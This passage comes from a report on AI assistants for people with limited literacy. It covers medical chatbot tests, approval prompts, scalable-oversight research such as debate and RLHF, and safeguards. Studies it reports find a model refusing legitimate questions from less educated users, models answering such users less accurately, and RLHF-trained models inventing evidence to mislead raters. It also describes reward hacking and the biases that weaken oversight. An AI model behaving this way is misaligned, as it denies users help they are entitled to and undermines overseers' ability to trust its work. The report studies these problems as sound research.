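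### Newer models

Participants used these models between August and October 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, but nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and members of the public. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people do with its help.

The closest thing to a repeat is a small test without real users. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent scripted messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. Each of the four scripted patients first sent a short, vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and revealed more dangerous facts later. In 9 of the 12 patient-model pairings, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered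 any questions.

One patient thought his vomiting was food poisoning. He had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, which can be fatal, but none of the three models began by asking about long-term illnesses or medicines. When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask questions before advising, none gave early advice in any of the 12 pairings, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The models did better at catching dangerous plans. Without any instruction, they corrected 8 of the 9 that patients mentioned, such as going to sleep and waiting for the symptoms to pass.

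Four invented patients can't show how often this happens. Results also depend on the test format. In one test, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to that finding, reports that more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points and attributes some of the errors to making the model choose from a list of answers.

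An assistant that asks questions before giving advice would probably help Noreen more than one with more medical knowledge. She may not know which facts matter, but she can answer a spoken question about whether she takes insulin. People also seem to like this approach. In a blinded, randomised comparison by Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025), participants rated an assistant that sought details first as more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary one, though their ratings don't show whether its advice was better.

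### Worse answers for some users

An assistant may also make more mistakes with Noreen than with other people. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's schooling, command of English and country of origin. For comparison, they also ran every question without a biography.

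On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native English speakers. On the science questions, the drop for users with little schooling was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and, for GPT-4, too small to be sure of. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little schooling.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% for users with no biography. In some refusals it gave the user's background as the reason, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers judged the language condescending or mocking in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anybody else, so the higher refusal rate applied only to Claude, although MIT News described it as true of the models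 in general.

The researchers presented the study at a conference in January 2026, but they tested models from 2024, and there seems to be no published retest with current ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that the biographies were caricatures, and hardly anyone begins a question by describing their schooling. Still, an assistant can infer similar information from how a person speaks and spells, and some now store what users have told them in earlier conversations.

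Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters who know little about a topic may give higher ratings to answers that agree with what they already believe. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem to know less.

Errors do more harm to people who can't notice them. Suppose Helen gets wrong answers 3% of the time and catches half of them, so she acts on wrong answers 1.5% of the time. If Noreen gets wrong answers 5% of the time and catches a tenth of them, she acts on wrong answers 4.5% of the time. The assistant is wrong less than twice as often for Noreen, but she acts on three times as many mistakes as Helen. Even if it were equally accurate for both women, Noreen would act on nearly twice as many.

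Noreen also learns nothing from an error she never discovers. When Helen catches a mistake about tax, she becomes more careful about tax. Noreen hears only fluent answers and has no reason to doubt them. Sterz and colleagues cite research on "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system after a long time without bad consequences. The company learns less too, because it hears about mistakes from the users who notice and complain, so it will probably be quicker to fix the ones that affect good readers.

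### Asking before acting

An assistant that acts for its user can ask for approval before each step. People usually deal with a phone permission once, when they set up an app, but these approval prompts keep coming. Much of the evidence about them comes from programmers, who have used such assistants the most.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't show that people are careless. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing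 most prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so real users may be somewhat more careful.

Many users stop looking at approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The rise could reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user can't make an informed choice.

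Yan's experiment comes closer to Noreen's situation because it excluded people who work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the unrequested ones. In that group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, 35% let it buy travel insurance for $12 and 35% let it read recent bank transactions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome the call to the airport. The money was also imaginary.

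Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group only, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, but that is very weak evidence that they had control, just as feeling informed about a consent form is very weak evidence of understanding it.

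### What a spoken yes shows

Better prompts do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the user knows that the file contains rows copied from the full invoices.

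Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The last column of the table applies the results to a hypothetical assistant that gets 1 in 50 of its proposed payments wrong, and shows what share of the payments the user approves would be wrong.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Wrong payments among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.2% |
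| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.0% |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 0.8% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 0.6% |

For the short description, the calculation is

P(wrong, given a yes) = (0.02 × 0.55) ÷ (0.02 × 0.55 + 0.98 × 0.917) ≈ 0.012

The payment has a 2% chance of being wrong before the user answers and a 1.2% chance after she approves it, so her approval is rather weak evidence that the payment is right. The best prompt halves the remaining risk, but even with it people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, and the difference between the two most detailed prompts could be due to chance. Participants were probably also more alert than usual, since half the requests in the study were harmful and real ones seldom are.

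A spoken yes may show even less, only that somebody near the phone heard a question and agreed. Noreen's granddaughter might have said it, or Noreen might have said it while looking for her keys or to be polite to a pleasant voice. She may also have missed the amount.

The assistant would learn more from a question she can't answer with yes. "Shall I pay the gas bill?" is easy for anyone to answer with yes. "I already paid the gas company for March. Shall I pay again, or leave it?" states the effect, as the best prompts in the study did, and makes her choose. But to ask it, the software must first have detected the double charge, and in that case it could hold the payment until she had spoken to the company.

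Users may also give more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They often reject a plan because they prefer another one, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, Noreen would probably think harder in one monthly conversation about which bills to pay than she would at forty separate prompts through the year.

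### What Noreen knows better than the assistant

Most of these experiments test people on facts that the system has and they lack. But Noreen knows more than the system about much of her own life. She knows that she paid the rent in cash last Friday, so a letter about missed rent must be a mistake. She also knows that her daughter pays the phone bill, that her brother would never write to ask for money, and that she has taken four of the white tablets a day for ten years.

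*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) finds that people interrupt an agent when it ignores something they care about, such as a price limit on a pair of shoes. Noreen needs no schooling to notice that an assistant has gone over her limit, as long as it tells her the price.

Noreen's knowledge of her own body matters just as much. Hua and colleagues cite a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, one model misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another user seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and then used it to test the model's suggestions, which Noreen could do by voice.

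But she can only catch mistakes that conflict with something she already knows, so she can't catch a wrong date for a new appointment or a wrong dose for a medicine she has never taken. She can also be wrong about her own body, like the patient with diabetes who blamed his vomiting on food. Hua and colleagues mention a test of ChatGPT Health in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this changed the system's recommendations, mostly towards less urgent care. An assistant that gives way whenever Noreen disagrees will therefore repeat her mistakes.

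A user's word should settle questions about her own life, such as which bill she disputes or who may see her letters. If she and the assistant disagree about the dose of a heart medicine, both should stop. If she says she has always taken four and the label seems to read two, the assistant should neither argue nor give in, but ring the pharmacist with her before the next dose is due.

Noreen's knowledge is most useful if the assistant asks for it before giving its own answer. Sterz and colleagues report that people judge a system's output more independently if they make up their own minds first, although they like such systems less. So the assistant could ask "How many of these do you usually take?" before it reads out the label, or "What do you normally pay for gas?" before it tells her the amount. She could answer from memory and experience, and would notice a large difference without reading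 anything. With a new medicine, or a first letter from a firm she has never heard of, she has no usual figure to compare, so someone else has to check the assistant's answer for her.

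## Scalable oversight and the people who do the judging

Some of that checking happens before Noreen opens the app. AI companies have people judge a model's answers during training, and those judgements shape the answers she will hear. If the judges approve fluent mistakes, she will hear more of them.

### How ratings steer a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to one question, and a human rater picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. It then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. This training rewards answers that look right to raters, and those answers are usually, but not always, right.

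Companies pay many of their raters, but users rate answers too. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which she prefers, presumably to train later models.

A thumbs-up button needs no reading, but one tap rates the whole answer. When the assistant reads out a hospital letter, Noreen can tell that the voice was clear and the explanation short, but not yet whether the date was right, so she may give a thumbs-up to an answer with the wrong date. Comparing two written answers is much harder, because she would have to read both, remember the first while reading the second, find where they differ, and know which is correct.

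### Methods that help a judge

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI to provide that help.

One method is to split the work into parts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking program built at Google DeepMind that breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, and rates each claim and then the sentence. The judge has less to remember because she deals with one claim at a time, but she still has to read the quotations, decide whether they support the claim, and put the parts back together. Splitting also can't reveal a line that the assistant skipped, because no claim about it appears on the list.

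Another method is critique, in which an AI points out possible flaws in an answer. In Community Notes, volunteers write and rate corrections to social media posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes how critique changes the rater's job from researching a claim to deciding between arguments. Raters don't have to find the flaw themselves, but they have to understand both the answer and the objection, and the objection may be wrong.

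In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The debates in the experiments below were about 600 to 800 words long, roughly the length of the two-page letter that Noreen can't read. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, they would take four to six minutes. The judge has to keep track of who claimed what, remember the opening when she reaches the last rebuttal, and notice when one side has failed to answer the other.

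Scalable oversight methods protect users only if checking an answer is easier than producing it, if AI help makes judges more accurate, and if the judges in the experiments resemble the people the answers will affect.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Checking work is sometimes far easier than doing it. Anyone can see that a key fits a lock without knowing how to cut one. Checking a written answer against a long text is harder, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 35 hired raters. They were native English speakers with experience of reading tasks, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each rater had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing which one a model had chosen and the model's argument for it.

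After RLHF, raters approved the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The raters' error rate rose from 41% to 48% with one reward model and from 43% to 59% with another, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers.

Ten computer science and electronic engineering students did no better at checking programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code, but their error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The models were small and are now old, and people given an hour would have caught more, but none of these raters had trouble reading.

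Noreen is worse placed, since checking what a letter says is as hard for her as reading it.

### What AI help does to accuracy

Early experiments followed a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and an answer key replaced the experts.

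*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of debate experiments between 2022 and 2024. Short debates did not help people with hard reading questions. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and human judges did much better with debate in a 2024 experiment of this kind. When no text was hidden, AI judges in another 2024 study did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. Debate therefore seems to help most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Noreen is a promising judge in that respect, because the debaters could read her letter and she can't.

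Carro's team then ran their own debates about technologies that few people know well. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested debates about Covid-19 claims. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table also includes Jain's fact-checking experiment, restricted to 280 sentences on which the program had low confidence in its verdict.

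| Experiment | Judges | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, exam questions with a chatbot | 4 hired workers | 57% | 75% |
| Bowman, questions on a long story in five minutes, with a chatbot | 4 other hired workers | 49% | 77% |
| Rahman, debate | 51 Americans | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman, single adviser | 68 Americans | 61% | 60% |
| Carro, debate | 92 native English speakers | 41% | 58% |
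| Carro, single adviser | 80 native English speakers | 51% | 49% |
| Jain, quotations from the web | About 70 people in each group | 69% | 73% |

Bowman's participants had four options for each question, so guessing would have got 25% right. With the chatbot's help, they also did better than the chatbot alone, which got at most 67% right. They asked it to quote the sentence that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On the exam questions, some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. These checks are useful, but they require a lot of quick reading. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, which lets people learn when to trust the chatbot, but real overseers seldom get that feedback.

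The single adviser is the closest of these to an ordinary assistant, and on average it did not help. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended up wrong in about half of those sessions. In Carro's experiment, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after they talked to the adviser, while their accuracy fell slightly.

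Judges did better with debate than with an adviser, though the gains should be discounted somewhat. Carro's judges chose between two options, so chance was 50%. They started below that and finished only a little above it. Those who began with a false general belief about the topic improved from 20% to 44%. The difference between the final scores of the debate and adviser groups is small enough to be due to chance. Rahman's debate judges had all taken part in the adviser phase, and the researchers kept those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen than the adviser group, although they started only two points ahead.

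The kind of help also matters. Jain and colleagues found that showing the program's search results and quotations helped raters when the program was right, without hurting them when it was wrong. When raters also saw the program's reasoning and verdict, they got up to 86% right where the program was right, but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. A one-round debate, in which raters saw two opposing arguments at once, didn't help.

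Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the program judged the sentences it was sure of and raters voted on the rest with quotations available. Over all 1,918 sentences, the program alone was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. With practice, raters reached 82.7% unaided. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

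Judges can also respond to how a side argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. When the researchers changed one side's presentation style, verdicts moved about nine points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They used only restyled debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a random change of style would probably have less effect.

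Judges in that experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers used only four stories and fixed the speaking order for each, so part of the gap may come from the stories. If the order effect is real, it could be larger for someone who listens to a debate and can't look back at it.

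### Who the judges were

Researchers have good reasons to select judges carefully, but most of their filters would exclude people with limited literacy. Bowman's story questions were meant for fluent English speakers with a college education. Rahman and colleagues started with 650 people, shortlisted 158 partly for the clarity and consistency of their answers, and ended with 51 in the debates. Their judges also had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in every round.

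Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people whose first language was English and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Liu and colleagues turned away anyone who twice failed a question about the instructions, and later excluded 29 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute. Of the OECD's four groups of low-skilled readers, the struggling readers would probably fail the checks, and the fast, inaccurate surface readers would probably be excluded for speed.

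Bowman's team also excluded two high scorers, one from each group of five, who scored 84% and 89% without help, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who do worse than the model. The published gains therefore come from capable readers who lack some particular knowledge.

Nobody seems to have run a debate experiment with people who read poorly, so it is hard to guess if they would gain more or less from debate. They might gain more because they start with less information, and Carro's less confident judges improved slightly more than the confident ones, though the difference could be due to chance. They might also gain less, like the patients with limited health literacy who enjoyed talking to Bickmore's animated character but still understood little of the consent form.

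### When fluent wording wins

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads more smoothly. Able raters prefer the correct answer 80% of the time. Other raters go by the fluent wording and prefer the correct answer only 40% of the time. If 30% of raters go by the wording, the correct answer wins

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

or 68% of comparisons. The training then works as intended, if less efficiently than it could. On a difficult topic, say the rules for disputing a debt, perhaps 90% of raters go by the wording. The correct answer now wins

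0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

or 44% of comparisons, and training favours the wrong answer. The balance tips when three-quarters of the raters go by the wording.

A reward model usually turns these percentages into scores with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the correct answer wins 68% of comparisons, it scores about 0.75 higher than the wrong one, and if it wins only 44%, it scores about 0.24 lower. The company then trains the model to produce answers that score higher.

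Hiring more raters of the same kind makes this worse. If 101 raters vote on a single comparison and each has a 44% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right only about 11% of the time. If each had a 68% chance, the majority would almost always be right.

The raters who judge by the wording need not be poor readers. On debt law, they would include most teachers and editors. But Noreen might be good at rating two replies to a letter about missed rent, if she has dealt with such letters before. The invented 40% would also probably change, since Wen's experiment suggests that training makes wrong answers more convincing.

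### Remedies and their costs

A company could test raters on questions whose answers it knows and give more weight to the judgments of those who do well. If it counted only the able raters, the correct answer would win 80% of comparisons on every topic. The statistically ideal weight for an independent rater who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This formula gives the able raters a weight of 1.39 and the others −0.41, so the company would count the second group's votes as evidence for the answer they rejected. That may be statistically sound, but it is a strange way to treat people after asking for their opinion. A written test would also partly measure reading, even if the company wanted to measure something else.

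Asking raters how confident they are is easier than testing them, but it is an unreliable substitute. When Carro's team combined the verdicts of three judges, counting their votes equally gave 62.5% accuracy and weighting them by confidence gave 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. In Liu's experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Experts could audit a sample of the ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Hiring experts with unlimited time to rate everything would cost too much, as Wen and colleagues point out, but a pharmacist could check a hundred comparisons about medicines. If the correct answer had won only 44 of them, the company would know to stop using ordinary ratings on that topic. It would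 have to repeat the audit for each topic, and it might overlook those that matter to Noreen, such as rent arrears or prepaid gas meters.

Another option is to ask for a rating after the outcome. Noreen can't judge the appointment date on the day she hears it, but she will know it was wrong if the hospital sends her home. If the assistant asked her that evening whether the appointment had gone as expected, she could answer by voice without reading anything. But delayed ratings arrive after the harm, and some mistakes never show. She may not notice the effect of a slightly low dose of heart medicine for years, and if she does fall ill, perhaps nobody will connect it with the assistant. The company would also need to keep a record of her hospital visits, which she might not want.

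A company could also simplify the debate and have two voices speak it. One voice might say, "The letter gives the 14th," and the other, "That is the old date. Look at the second line." Noreen can then check the number herself. In Liu's experiment, judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that evidence people can check helps them judge, though the better judges may simply have been the ones who looked for evidence. Such a debate should be short, and the company should vary which side speaks first. Simplifying leaves things out, however, and whoever simplifies decides what. Disputes that depend on several conditions at once, such as whether two medicines are safe together, may be too complicated to shorten this way.

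Finally, an AI judge could replace the raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses one to discourage reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. The judge decides whether solutions to math problems are correct, and it is instructed to accept facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof. An AI judge doesn't tire of reading, but it may not gain from debate as people do. In Carro's experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

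Rahman and colleagues got better results when they told AI judges to imitate particular people, including their age, schooling and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The result is useful for questions of fact, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI imitating Noreen would stumble over the same word she does.

### What screening leaves out

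Most of these remedies reduce the influence of people who judge poorly, who would often include people with limited literacy. Researchers already screen raters in advance and typically prefer a minimum level of education, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two public collections of ratings for which all raters had to be fluent in English. One collection also used degrees to decide who qualified. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that developers often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

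The choice of raters can change the results a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that inconsistent answers may not express real preferences, in which case removing those raters reduces noise. But a rater who misreads a question once and reads it correctly the next time will also look inconsistent, and she may have firm views about what harms her.

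The harm from excluding a rater with limited literacy depends on what the company is asking. Whether a tablet is safe with alcohol is a question of fact, and her vote shouldn't settle it. But she can judge better than a graduate whether an explanation of arrears is clear enough to act on. Raters with degrees may well prefer a thorough answer that she could not follow.

Including a fair share of people like her would not solve this. Suppose that 75% of confident readers prefer the long answer to the short one, but only 10% of people with limited literacy do. If the panel matches the OECD's figures, with 26% limited readers, the long answer still wins

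0.74 × 0.75 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.58

or 58% of comparisons. A single reward model would teach the assistant to give everybody the long answer. The company would have to keep the groups' ratings apart and train the assistant to suit its answer to the person asking. It should also find out whether people understood the short answer, for instance with a teach-back, because a preference for an answer doesn't show that it was clear.

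A sensible division of labour would be to check facts using experts and outcomes, and to have the people who must use an answer rate its clarity. They would need to be able to rate by voice, since a rating page with two columns of text would exclude them again. Accuracy and clarity can't always be judged separately. Leaving out a rare side effect makes an answer clearer but less complete, and somebody has to decide whether the omission is acceptable.

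### Experts have the same difficulty

Specialists also find recent models harder to monitor than earlier ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games, including debate. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the system grew stronger.

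A programmer with ten minutes to approve a thousand lines of an AI's code is in much the same position as Noreen with her letter. Both depend on the system's account of a text they can't get through, and a smooth account may satisfy either of them. The difference is one of degree, since the programmer has better tools, colleagues to ask and usually the option of waiting until tomorrow.

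## Safeguards that do not depend on the user's understanding

If neither Noreen nor a programmer can check everything an AI system does, somebody else has to make its mistakes rarer or less harmful. Makers of dangerous household products have done this for decades, because small children can't read warnings.

### Medicine bottles that small children can't open

Medicines and household products once killed about 500 American children under five a year. The first remedies relied on informing people. *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports that children kept dying after a 1960 law required cautionary labels on hazardous products and a national Poison Prevention Week followed. In Essex County, Ontario, ten years of vigorous public education also achieved little.

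Two trials tested child-resistant packaging, such as caps that an adult has to push and turn. Around a military base in Washington State, families reported 27 incidents of children swallowing drugs, when researchers would have expected 210. The other trial, in Ontario, had similarly good results, and in 1970 Congress passed a law that allowed regulators to require such packaging.

The CPSC estimates that child-resistant packaging cut the death rate from prescription medicines among children under five by up to 45%, or about 24 deaths a year, after adjusting for changes in medicine use and the general fall in accidental deaths among children. For aspirin the reduction was 34%. Deaths from all the products covered by the packaging rules fell much further, from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016 to 2018, according to the CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities*, but better emergency treatment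 probably explains some of the drop.

Child-resistant packaging requires no competence from the child, but it depends on the competence of the designer and of the adult who puts the cap back on. The official test therefore covers both children and adults. Testers give a package to 200 children aged about four, who get five minutes to open it, then a demonstration and five more minutes. The package fails if more than 20% of the children open it, or if fewer than 90 of 100 adults can open and close it properly within five minutes.

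The adults who tested child-resistant packaging were originally 18 to 45 years old. A 1986 study then found that grandparents' medicines were poisoning children. Many older people couldn't manage the caps, so they left them loose or off. Since 1998 the test for most packages has used adults aged 50 to 70. An AI company that tests its "stop" command only on its own staff could similarly fail to notice that some users can't use it.

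*Paediatric poisoning fatalities* says the packaging delays children more than it stops them, and reports that over half of child poisonings still involve medicines in packages that meet the standard. The packages can still be effective, because that share mostly reflects how common they are. If 90% of medicines came in them and they halved the risk, they would still account for 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, of poisonings.

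The comparison with AI is limited because a cap keeps medicine away from someone who should not have it, whereas Noreen is the adult the assistant is meant to help. The equivalent for her is a safeguard that stops the assistant until she lets it continue.

### Defaults, limits, delays and refunds

A safe default is a cautious setting that applies when the user does nothing. An assistant could, for example, leave bill payments off and keep chats out of training until the user asks to change this. Such defaults protect people from choices they don't know they are making, as when a shopkeeper clicks through the settings for a customer. Designers must be competent enough to guess what most users would want. They must also be willing to choose cautious settings, and a company that gains from training on chats will be tempted to make training the default.

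A spending limit caps the damage from any mistake, including kinds nobody foresaw. Aspirin makers adopted something like it in 1966, agreeing to put no more than 36 low-dose tablets in a bottle of children's aspirin. A child could still open the bottle but would be less likely to swallow a dangerous dose. If Noreen's assistant can spend at most £250 a month, she can't lose more than that in a month. The limit won't catch a £45 gas bill paid twice, though, and one winter it will block a genuine bill for £260. She then needs to be able to lift the limit by voice, which brings back a prompt she may approve too readily.

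A delay gives other people time to notice a mistake. Suppose the assistant holds each payment for three days. Noreen catches one double payment in ten, her daughter, who gets a text message about each payment, catches a third, and the gas company's own software catches half. If they miss errors independently of one another, the chance that somebody catches a double payment is

1 − 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70

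although none of them is reliable alone. They won't be independent if the daughter sees only the assistant's mistaken summary. Delays can also do harm, for example when Noreen needs credit on a prepaid meter tonight.

Making actions easy to reverse limits the harm from mistakes that other safeguards miss. Under Britain's Direct Debit Guarantee, a bank must immediately refund in full any payment taken in error, even if the customer has never read the guarantee. Somebody still has to notice the error, so a refund would protect Noreen better if the company looked for duplicate payments and returned the money without waiting for a complaint. But nobody can reverse a swallowed tablet, a missed appointment, or a stranger having read her letter.

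### Testing before release

Testing protects against mistakes the testers thought to look for. If an assistant makes 300 test payments without an error, that is good evidence only that it gets fewer than 1% wrong. Showing that it gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong takes about 30,000 error-free payments. Even at that rate, an assistant that pays three bills a month for each of a million people would make 300 wrong payments a month, so a company that tests well still needs to offer refunds.

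The testers must also choose realistic tests. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent that helps mothers in rural India enrol in a health programme by phone. The agent reads out the questions on a form one at a time, and a language model turns the answers into entries. Given perfect transcripts, several leading models filled in more than 99% of the fields correctly. When the transcripts came from speech recognition on recordings of five Hindi-speaking women, some made in noisy places or far from the microphone, most combinations of those models and speech recognisers got between 84% and 93% of the fields right. In one combination, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 58.7%.

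If each field has a 93% chance of being right and errors are independent, a form with ten fields has only about a 48% chance of being entirely right. The researchers deliberately made the test hard, for instance by choosing district names that are difficult to spell, so real calls may go better. But a company that tested only typed questions would have expected almost no errors.

FormBharo also checks the language model's work with fixed rules. If a phone number doesn't have ten digits or a birth date isn't in the past, the agent asks again. The caller doesn't need to understand these rules, and they let smaller, cheaper models match or beat the leading ones. But the rules catch only impossible answers, so they miss a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit. Reading the number back is an easy way to let a caller catch that mistake, even if she can't read. Dalmia and colleagues, however,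 marked the agent's replies down for repeating the caller's answer, presumably because repetition slows the call.

### Loyalty, liability and helpers

Limits and tests do little against an assistant that competently serves someone else's interests. If an energy supplier pays the company behind the assistant a commission, the assistant might recommend that supplier to Noreen without saying anything false. A duty to act in the user's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, would forbid this. India's data protection rules contain a small example. They provide for "consent managers", registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. These companies must act as fiduciaries, which means putting the user's interests first.

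Enforcing this duty requires competent judges and regulators, and evidence from inside the company. Noreen would hardly ever discover a breach herself, so someone else needs the power to inspect the company. The duty also leaves the company to judge what is good for her, and the company could be wrong.

Liability makes the company pay for the harm its product does. If each of the 300 wrong payments a month costs £45 plus £10 to put right, the total is £16,500. A check that costs £10,000 a month and prevents four-fifths of them would save £13,200, so it is worth buying for a company that bears the loss. A company whose users bear the loss has much less reason to buy it. However, liability works only when somebody claims, and people with limited literacy may not notice the loss or be able to complete the claim form. A company might also respond by turning away the customers who seem most likely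 to cost it money.

Other people can also help directly. A pharmacist, librarian or adviser can check a doubtful answer, and a daughter can look at unusual payments. But helpers aren't always competent or honest, and relatives sometimes steal. Noreen may also not want her daughter to read a letter from a clinic. The assistant could send the daughter only the amount and payee of a payment, and let Noreen change helpers by voice. Trained helpers also cost money. The field study in *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) used 21 local volunteers to assist 315 women in rural India, one for every 15 participants.

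### Whom the law relies on

Some laws rely on the user understanding something, while others make companies, trained staff or courts responsible for protecting the user. The table sorts the main laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Relies on | If the user can't read the notice |
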